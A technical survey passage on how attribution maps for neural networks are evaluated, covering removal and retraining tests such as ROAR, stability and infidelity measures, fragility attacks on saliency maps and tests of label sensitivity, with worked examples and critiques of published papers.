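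For any linear model, integrated gradients gives the best ranking under a fixed replacement value when it uses that value as its baseline. A test that blacks out pixels therefore favors methods that use a black baseline.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result. On a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the tester replaces features with zero. When the tester adds uniform noise to features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score, because the size of the effect then depends only on the weights. But the paper's noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the model's output on average when a feature has a positive weight. The result makes sense as a deletion test only if the noise lowers the output.

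Picard and colleagues then scored more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 replacements, but the reason is worrying. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, and about 80% of its score came from images that were still far from that data, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's features. Most of the deletion score came from more normal images. A map can score well on insertion by quickly restoring whatever brings the image closer to the training data.

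Replacements that removed more information also made the images less like the training data. Most replacements were not neutral either, because the network confidently predicted some class even when its input contained only the replacement.

Patch size matters because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Replacing one pixel along an edge with an average colour may leave the edge visible, while replacing a whole square removes it. The same number of pixels covers a smaller share of a higher-resolution image. Tomsett and colleagues note that one pixel covers 0.1% of a 32 by 32 image, while a 9 by 9 square covers only 0.16% of a 224 by 224 one.

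The test's result can also depend on whether the tester records the logit or the probability. Suppose the three-feature model has one competing class, with a logit fixed at 0. Removing two features in turn lowers the predicted class's logit from 12 to 8 to 6, but its probability only falls from 0.99999 to 0.9997 to 0.998. Conversely, a feature that adds 3 to every class's logit changes the logits but not the probabilities.

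Other tests measure changes in the model's decisions. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tracks a classifier's accuracy as regions of the input are removed, in addition to the usual curves. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the language model's prediction flips. More flips mean a stronger effect, so a higher area under the deletion curve is better in this test. Counting flips misses any change in the output that is too small to change the prediction.

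### Retraining after removal

A network's output may fall after pixels are removed because the network has never seen such damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to rule this out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images. The new network learns that the flat colour is uninformative, so if its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels must have carried information about the class.

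Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 versions of attribution methods on three large image datasets. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

On ImageNet, the network's accuracy on intact images was 76.68%. Removing a random 90% of the pixels reduced it to 0.5% without retraining, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore kept most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the drop without retraining occurred because the network had not been trained on such images.

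The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They did no better than the edge detector. Averaging noisy maps, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

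The sign of the scores explains a little of this. A signed ranking puts pixels with large negative scores last, although removing them may change the output a lot. Squaring a map ranks pixels by size alone, and this raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Ranking by size doesn't explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

ROAR has a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge: the network that it tests is not the one that the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. Their own artificial example shows how the two can come apart. Each data point has 16 features:

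$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is non-zero for only four features. A ranking that put those four last looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly as the other twelve were removed. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until 75% of the features had been removed. Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that ROAR exposed a bad ranking.

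But a linear model can use the other twelve features to cancel noise. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features and is much larger than the signal, so the model can estimate it from the twelve and subtract it from the four. Removing the twelve disrupts this calculation in the original model, but a model retrained without them can learn to cancel the noise using only the four. A map that gives the twelve features importance is therefore correct for the original model, even though it is marked as wrong under ROAR. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which is more useful for choosing which features to collect than for auditing a particular network.

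The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied ROAR to bird photographs with two rankings that ignore the model. One removed scattered random pixels and the other removed a random rectangle. With half of each image removed, the retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, accuracy fell to 62% and 5%. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves its outline visible.

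This suggests that simply blurring the map can improve a ROAR score. Song and colleagues tried it on three datasets with nine maps and three levels of removal. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Yet blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map.

In an extreme constructed example, the input has two pixels and the label depends only on the first. The original map points to the first pixel for half of the models and to the second for the other half. Changing the map to always point to the first pixel makes its ROAR score perfect, even though the map no longer depends on the model.

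Blurring a map sometimes justifies a better score, because averaging can remove noise and make the map more accurate even though it loses information. This doesn't justify the random rectangles' scores. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' lead may come from the shape of what they removed, but ROAR scores alone aren't enough to tell how much. A tester should at least include a random control with patches of similar size.

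### How far removal metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether removal metrics give consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 images. They compared the absolute gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to LRP), and used an edge detector as a control.

They scored each map by AOPC, removing up to 100 pixels in both orders, and by a measure called faithfulness, which is the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in output when only that pixel is altered. The two measures can differ for good reason. In the example $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, altering either feature alone doesn't change the output, while removing both in turn takes it to zero.

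When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with average-colour replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first nearly reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition best and gradient times input last. The edge detector does not use the network, so a high score with this removal order cannot show that an attribution map depends on the network.

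Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with an average removes little information that the network uses. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to evidence against the class, and a signed ranking puts these pixels at the bottom, so they are removed first. On the 1,600 images where the network was less confident, these two methods did better than random under this order, as one would expect if removing contrary evidence raises the network's output for the class.

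They also correlated pairs of scores across images, separately for each attribution method. The table gives the range of these correlations over the four methods, with average-colour replacement unless otherwise noted.

| Scores compared | Sign expected if they agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC most relevant first: average against random colours | Positive | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| AOPC: most against least relevant first | Negative | 0.16 to 0.77 |
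| Faithfulness against AOPC, most relevant first | Positive | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Faithfulness against AOPC, least relevant first | Negative | −0.22 to −0.09 |

The positive correlations in the second row are worse than they look, because the two scores should be negatively correlated if they agree. For a good map, removing the top-ranked pixels first should cause a large drop in the model's output, and removing the bottom-ranked pixels first should cause a small one. The positive values suggest that both scores partly measure how easily the output for an image drops, regardless of which pixels are removed.

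The metrics also ranked the methods differently from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. An average over 10,000 images can be very precise and still be of little help in deciding which map to trust for the next image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these tests, adds that a consistent metric may still measure the wrong thing.

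Tomsett and colleagues present these results, which all come from one small network, as showing that removal metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend running the same checks on one's own model and data.

### Attempts at better removal tests

Several newer tests try to remove information without making strange images. Picard and colleagues adjust a replacement image until the inputs to the model's last layer are close to zero, so the image gives that model almost no evidence for any class. This image balanced removing information with staying near the training data better than the other replacements they tried, but each model needs its own.

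Some researchers advise against using an image generator to fill in the removed parts of an image. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the removed snow with more snow. The network's score for "husky" won't fall, so an attribution map that correctly marked the snow as important will appear to have failed.

ROAD, a test that Rong and colleagues published in 2022, replaces removed pixels with a noisy mixture of the surrounding ones and doesn't retrain the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses it with both removal orders. However, Song and colleagues found that blurred maps have the same advantage in ROAD as in ROAR, scoring better in 78 of 81 comparisons.

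*Learn to Rank* averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements, and also reports the insertion area minus the deletion area. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice of replacement, but it can conceal a reversal like the one in the three-feature example. Combining scores doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Blücher and colleagues proposed a metric called SRG to make rankings more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that its rankings still varied when they used more methods and replacements.

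Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with the largest possible insertion area. They prove that the best ranking contains the best set of features of every size, provided that each best set contains all the smaller best sets. Features that work only in combination break this condition. For $f(x) = \max(2x_3, 3x_1x_2)$ at (1, 1, 1), the best single feature to keep is $x_3$, but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no ranking can have both the best single feature at the top and the best pair in the top two places.

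A good score on a removal test is weak evidence that a map is right if the map was optimised for that test. Møller and colleagues therefore also report other measures, including a parameter randomisation test, which their method passes. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the kept pixels are enough to produce the output along that particular sequence of images. The network may reach that output through different internal steps than it used for the full image.

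Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, observe that ordinary removal changes the inputs and retraining changes the model. They instead train a network on images with a small trigger pattern that forces a chosen prediction, so they know which pixels the attribution map should highlight. They then replace the highlighted pixels with those of the clean image, which avoids an arbitrary replacement value, and check whether the normal prediction returns. However, this tests how well a method finds one strong, artificial feature, and the method might do worse on the many weak features in an ordinary photograph.

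### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

A removal test measures how a model's output changes when a feature is removed. Users often want to know the effect of changing a feature instead, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can't in general be used to answer such questions. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it.

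Three functions of one feature show the problem, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the difference between the output at the feature's actual value and the output at zero. The attribution is 1 in every row, although increasing the input slightly would raise the output of one function, leave another unchanged and lower the third. The attribution correctly measures the effect of setting the feature to zero, but it contains no information about the slope, which the gradient gives exactly.

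The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for either behaviour and any attribution value, some model has that behaviour and that value. They build a model that depends on a single feature, so linearity and completeness again reduce the attribution to the output minus its average over the baseline. They can then choose the model's values far from the input to produce the desired attribution without changing its behaviour nearby.

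It follows that no rule for reading the attribution can beat guessing in the worst case. If TPR and TNR are the lowest true-positive and true-negative rates that the rule achieves over all the candidate models, then

$$\text{TNR} \leq 1 - \text{TPR}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which is normally true of a black image or a set of training examples. It also requires a range of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks easily meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal their behaviour.

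The theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method's result. Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, because integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and asked whether raising an individual feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range.

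SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all five methods performed close to chance on images. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, so it can't fully explain the image result. Part of the reason may be that a single pixel has little effect on the model's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, a user can run the model on changed inputs instead of using the attribution map. In their example, ten pixels hold a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input does, about 20,000 runs of the model detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false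 alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works for testing a few pixels but not a whole image.

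## Testing input changes that leave the output almost unchanged

Removal tests check whether a map highlights the features that affect the output. A map can also fail by shifting importance between features when the model's response has stayed the same. Suppose a hospital re-encodes its scans so that black is −1 instead of 0, and adjusts its network so that every diagnosis stays the same. A doctor would expect the heatmaps to stay the same too.

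### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, turned this idea into a test. They add the same vector $m$ to every input and change the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. A first-layer neuron computes $w^\top x + b$ before its nonlinearity. If its new bias is $b - w^\top m$, the shifted input gives the same result:

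$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b$$

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the score and its gradient stay the same.

In the linear example, class A's score is $3x_1 - x_2$, which equals 5 at (2, 1). Adding (1, 1) moves the input to (3, 2) and would raise the score to 7, but subtracting 2 from A's bias brings it back to 5. The gradient is (3, −1) in both cases, while gradient times input changes from (6, −1) to (9, −2).

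Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units that reached 98.3% accuracy. The original pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the shifted pixels from −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input did not. White strokes have the value 0 in the new encoding, so gradient times input assigns no importance to the digit and all of it to the background.

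Passing this test is weak evidence for a method. Guided backpropagation passes because it never multiplies by the input's values, and a map that did not depend on the model or the input would also pass.

### How the baseline decides the result

The result for integrated gradients depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the map in the linear example becomes (9, −2), the same as for gradient times input. If the baseline moves with the data to (1, 1), the map stays at (6, −1).

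On MNIST, integrated gradients likewise failed with a baseline of zeros and passed with a black image (every pixel set to the lowest value in the data). An image of zeros is black before the shift and white after it, so the two maps use opposite baselines.

A black baseline works only if the shift is the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead, integrated gradients failed with both baselines. In the linear example, a shift of (1, 0) with a bias change of −3 keeps the score at 5. The lowest value in the data is still 0, so the "black" baseline stays at (0, 0) and the map becomes (9, −1).

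One can even choose the shift so that gradient times input equals a target map $\hat{s}$, by setting each entry to $m_i = \hat{s}_i / g_i - x_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient. In the linear example, a shift of (−2, −11) and a bias change of −5 turn the map into (0, 10), and the score is still 5. Kindermans and colleagues used this formula to put a hand-drawn cat into the map of a digit, keeping the shift within 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from integrated gradients with either baseline. It did not appear in the maps from PatternAttribution, because that method estimates its reference point from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and output, and adding a constant doesn't change a covariance.

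SmoothGrad gets the same result as the method it averages, so it passes when it averages gradients and fails when it averages gradient times input. Listing a pass or fail by method name alone can therefore mislead. In the summary table of *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) mark SmoothGrad as passing and integrated gradients as failing, though they add in the text that the baseline matters.

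A changed map may not be a fault. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or present the map as the one correct answer. That seems right for integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, it compares the image with black in one encoding and with white in the other, and both maps are correct for their baselines. People who use gradient times input may not realise that they have chosen a baseline, so they should report how the pixels were encoded along with the map.

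The test also changes an input and a parameter together, so it doesn't isolate input sensitivity or model sensitivity. If only the input changed, the score in the example would rise to 7, and a user might well want a different map. Implementation invariance doesn't require the two networks' maps to match, because the networks give different scores for the same input values and are therefore different functions. A tester should report this result separately from those of tests that keep the model fixed.

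Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradient, even if their weights differ. Guided backpropagation can give different maps for two such networks. Kindermans and colleagues write that the gradient would too, which is wrong.

### Max-sensitivity and infidelity

Stability tests leave the model alone and change the input slightly. For input changes of size up to $r$, Yeh and colleagues give this formula for max-sensitivity:

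$$\text{SENS}_{\text{max}}(A, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \| A(y, c, f) - A(x, c, f) \|$$

An older measure, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides the change in the map by the change in the input. This ratio has no upper limit in a ReLU network, because the gradient can jump between two points that are arbitrarily close. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are finite.

Yeh and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.1 and took the largest difference over 50 random samples. They first scaled every map to length 1, because halving a method's scores would otherwise halve its max-sensitivity. Two maps of length 1 are at most 2 apart, and about 1.41 apart if they are uncorrelated. Fifty samples can easily miss the worst case, so the true maximum may be higher.

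Because even a constant map gets a perfect max-sensitivity of 0, Yeh and colleagues pair the measure with infidelity, which is how badly a map predicts the effect of larger changes:

$$\text{INFD}(A, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[ \big( I^\top A(x, c, f) - (f_c(x) - f_c(x - I)) \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The first term is the drop in output that the map predicts, and the rest is the actual drop.

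In the linear example, let $I$ remove either the first feature, (2, 0), or the second, (0, 1), with equal probability. The actual drops in output are 6 and −1. The gradient (3, −1) predicts both exactly, so its infidelity is 0. A constant map of (1, 1) predicts drops of 2 and 1, so its infidelity is (16 + 4)/2 = 10. Both maps have a max-sensitivity of 0, because the gradient of a linear model is also constant, so max-sensitivity alone can't show which map is right.

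The scores in a gradient times input map already include the feature values, so the predicted drop in the output for this kind of map is the sum of the removed features' scores. Yeh and colleagues compare these maps separately from maps whose scores don't include the feature values.

Which method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on the distribution of $I$. The gradient does if $I$ changes one feature by a tiny amount, occlusion does if $I$ removes one feature at a time, and the Shapley value does if $I$ removes random sets of features with a particular weighting. In general, the map with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit of the output changes to $I$. Yeh and colleagues used this result to build two new methods, one for when $I$ removes random squares from an image and one for when it replaces the image with a noisy baseline. These methods score well because they were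 built to minimise infidelity, so infidelity is no more a neutral standard than the score of a removal test.

### When smoothing helps

SmoothGrad's averaging can be applied to any attribution method, not only the gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed map's max-sensitivity is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around the input. When the input moves, each original map changes by at most its max-sensitivity, so the average of the maps can't change by more than the average of their max-sensitivities.

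This stability can improve accuracy. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that responds to only one of them at a time. Which one it responds to changes whenever the gap between them passes a whole number. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). The first gradient gives $b$ no importance, yet raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 would raise the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a large area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise of 2.

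The original gradient is still correct, because raising $b$ from 11.9 to 11.95 doesn't change the output. Sarpong and Commey describe a conflict between fidelity at a point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood, and smoothing favours the second.

A second theorem gives conditions under which smoothing doesn't raise infidelity. The smoothed map's infidelity is at most $C_2 / (1 - 2\sqrt{C_1})$ times the average infidelity of the original maps at nearby points. $C_1$ is small when the model's response varies much less from point to point than the map's predictions do. $C_2$ is small when the errors of neighbouring maps cancel. The paper requires $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but this must be a slip, because the bound is positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4.

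The table shows average results over 50 images, with max-sensitivity first and infidelity second. Lower is better for both.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56, 2.38 | 1.15, 15.99 | 1.16, 0.25 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.28, 1.89 | 1.15, 13.94 | 0.59, 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47, 1.88 | 1.08, 16.03 | 0.93, 0.24 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.26, 1.72 | 0.90, 15.90 | 0.48, 0.23 |
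| Optimised for square removal | 0.24, 0.46 | 0.99, 2.27 | 1.33, 0.04 |

Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both infidelity and max-sensitivity in every case. Smoothing never made either measure worse, but two results were ties, including the max-sensitivity of gradient times input on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity and barely changed infidelity. The method with by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet was also the least stable, so a tester who chose by stability would have rejected it first.

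When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Choosing the radius by max-sensitivity alone will therefore result in too much smoothing.

Another experiment tested whether maps with lower infidelity help people tell which part of the input a network uses. It used two networks trained on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one of which relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed which part each network used. Smoothing the gradient reduced its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, one more correct answer out of 32. Accuracy reached 88% with a map optimised for low infidelity. However, the perturbation $I$ used to compute that map removed the left or right half of the image, so the method was given the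 two regions to compare in advance.

### When nearby inputs need different maps

A small change in the input can be a large change for the model, but max-sensitivity doesn't account for this. For the model $f(x) = x_1 + 20\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, the output at (1, 0.95) is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 1.05), the output is 2 and the gradient is (1, 20). The second feature now strongly affects the output, and the map should show it, but max-sensitivity counts this correct change against the gradient.

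Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) also warns that stability measures assume a smooth model. Nielsen and colleagues want maps to be unaffected by harmless noise but to change when an attack alters the network's decision. One definition quoted in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) limits stability to changes in unimportant features. This avoids the problem, but the tester must then know which features are unimportant before testing a method meant to identify them.

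Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the change in the map with the change in the model. They propose three measures, which divide the relative change in the map by the change in the input, in the network's internal representation, or in its logits $h$. The version for logits is relative output stability:

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\| \big(A(x) - A(x')\big) / A(x) \big\|}{\max\big( \| h(x) - h(x') \|, \epsilon_{\min} \big)}$$

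Here $x'$ ranges over slightly altered inputs that the model puts in the same class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the logits don't change. High values mean low stability, despite the name. The numerator divides each feature's change by its original score without a similar safeguard, so the formula gives no valid result for the gradient (1, 0) above.

The tests covered six attribution methods and a random control on credit, bail and income data, using 100 people from each dataset and 50 altered copies of each person's record. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable, by an average of 12.7%, on the two measures that use the model's internal representation or logits.

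### Output-similarity robustness

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, December 2025) proposed choosing the comparison inputs by the model's output. It showed that noise that looks harmless can greatly affect a network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, the network classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. If the attribution maps differ on such copies, the cause may be the network rather than the attribution method. Some tests discard copies whose predicted class changes, but Yeh and colleagues' definition of max-sensitivity does not.

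Kiourti and colleagues call an input $\tilde{x}$ similar to $x$ if it is within a distance $\rho$ and its logit for the predicted class $y$ differs by at most $\delta$:

$$S = \{ \tilde{x} : |f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \; \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho \}$$

Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the map for $x$ and the maps for these inputs, so lower is better:

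$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \in S} \big[ \| A(x) - A(\tilde{x}) \|_2 \big]$$

To find similar inputs, they train a separate generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image, using about 1,500 copies of that image. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. Extra training terms keep the generated images in the same class and control their logits. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. The printed formula for the logit term rewards a drop of at least $\delta$, which is the opposite of the definition, but the generated images they show are within $\delta$ of the original.

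The main experiment compared well-trained networks with networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. The well-trained networks reached 83.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on the X-rays, compared with 56.9% and 76.5% for the briefly trained ones. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks on each dataset, but an older sensitivity measure did not. It ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the briefly trained one, and on the X-rays guided backpropagation fell from third to last.

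Kiourti and colleagues take the steady ranking as a sign that OSR measures the method rather than the network. But the ranking could also stay the same because OSR doesn't rescale the maps, so a method that produces larger numbers gets a worse score on any network. A constant map still gets a perfect score. Kiourti and colleagues also set $\delta$ to 5, which is too loose for an output that is supposed to be almost unchanged. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit reduces its odds by a factor of about 150.

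OSR corrects a real flaw, since with a $\delta$ of 0.5 it would exclude the pair of inputs in the earlier example, where the output doubled. Kiourti and colleagues present it as the first measure to use similarity as measured by the model, but Agarwal and colleagues had already used the logits in 2022. OSR's new step is to search for similar inputs beyond those made by adding small random noise.

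But a model can give similar outputs while using different features. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ gives 1 at both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second. Both maps are right, but OSR would count the difference between them as a lack of robustness. Agarwal and colleagues' measure based on internal representations suits this case better, if the tester has access to the model's internals.

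SmoothGrad came second on OSR but had the lowest fidelity, which led Kiourti and colleagues to ask whether there is a trade-off between the two. This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, but they compared each map with its own smoothed version, which is the fairer test of smoothing. Kiourti and colleagues measure fidelity by resetting random sets of pixels, half of the image on MNIST, and correlating the drop in output with the pixels' total attribution. Resetting a black pixel to black has no effect, though its gradient may be large, so this measure favours maps that multiply by the input.

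### Fragility attacks

Random noise may miss the changes that disturb a map most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for these changes. Their attack alters the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label and limiting the change to each pixel. They tested it on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it. Of the three main methods they attacked, integrated gradients was the hardest to disturb.

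Even randomly raising or lowering each pixel's value by 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the original top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. This figure overstates the change a viewer would notice, because the maps kept their overall shape and a pixel that leaves the top 1,000 may be replaced by its neighbour.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility by the model's curvature. A small change $\delta$ in the input alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient can't be attacked. For a single curved unit $g(w^\top x)$, every entry of the gradient changes by the same relative amount:

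$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top \delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can have a large combined effect. But a single unit changes all entries of the attribution map by the same factor, which leaves their relative importance the same. Shifting the map's focus from a truck to a cloud takes at least two units that respond differently to the change.

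Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that their attacks reveal a fragile network, not broken attribution methods, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered input. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) supports this conclusion, reporting that training an MNIST network against such attacks made its gradient maps much more robust, with little effect on accuracy.

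Yeh and colleagues also found lower max-sensitivity and infidelity on an MNIST network trained to resist adversarial examples. For gradient times input, max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21. The size of that drop is doubtful, because their main experiment gives 0.56 for an ordinary network, and two maps of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. Infidelity is also hard to compare across networks because it is measured in squared units of output, so a network whose output changes less will tend to score lower even if its maps are no better.

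Making a network more robust doesn't necessarily make its attribution maps more faithful. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) added scaled attribution maps to images and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a faithful map should cause a steep drop. Robust networks did not generally score better. The test may underrate their maps, though, because a network trained to withstand small changes should lose less accuracy however good the map is.

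The attribution method still matters, because some methods produce maps that are harder to disturb than others on the same network. To find out why a particular map changed, a tester can measure infidelity at both the original and the altered input. If it is low at both, the map changed because the model's response did. If it is high at the altered input, the method has failed there. The result can depend on the size of the perturbation $I$ used to measure infidelity. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 0.9), the gradient (1, 0) exactly predicts the effect of lowering $x_1$ by 0.05. If $x_1$ falls to zero, the gradient predicts a drop of 1, but the output falls by only 0.1.

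## Testing whether the map depends on the label being explained

The tests so far change the input but explain the same label throughout. In a label test, the tester keeps the input and the model fixed and compares the maps for two target labels. If a network uses different parts of a picture to recognise a dog and a cat, but a method produces the same map for both, the map doesn't explain what is specific to either class.

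### The basic procedure

1. Choose an input and two target labels.
2. Compute a map for each label's logit with identical settings. If the method draws random noise or masks, use the same draws for both.
3. Compare the maps with a similarity score, keeping their signs.
4. Check how much the maps should differ, for example by masking a region and recording the change in both logits.
5. Repeat this for many inputs.

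Without shared random draws, two RISE maps for the same label would differ, and a tester could mistake the noise for label sensitivity.

A similarity score means little without step 4. In the linear example, gradient times input gives (6, −1) for A and (2, 2) for B. These maps should differ, because removing the first feature lowers A's score by 6 and B's by 2. But a third class C with weights (3, −1.1) would have the map (6, −1.1), which is correctly almost the same as A's. Photographs raise the same problem, because a network may recognise two breeds of dog mostly by the same ears and snout.

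Some methods give similar maps for two classes even when the classes are in different parts of the image. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) explained the labels "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" for a picture of a dog and a cat. Guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution gave very similar maps for both labels. SmoothGrad did better, although its "cat" map also highlighted the dog. Leon Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several modified backpropagation methods by switching to a random class. A later section explains the cause.

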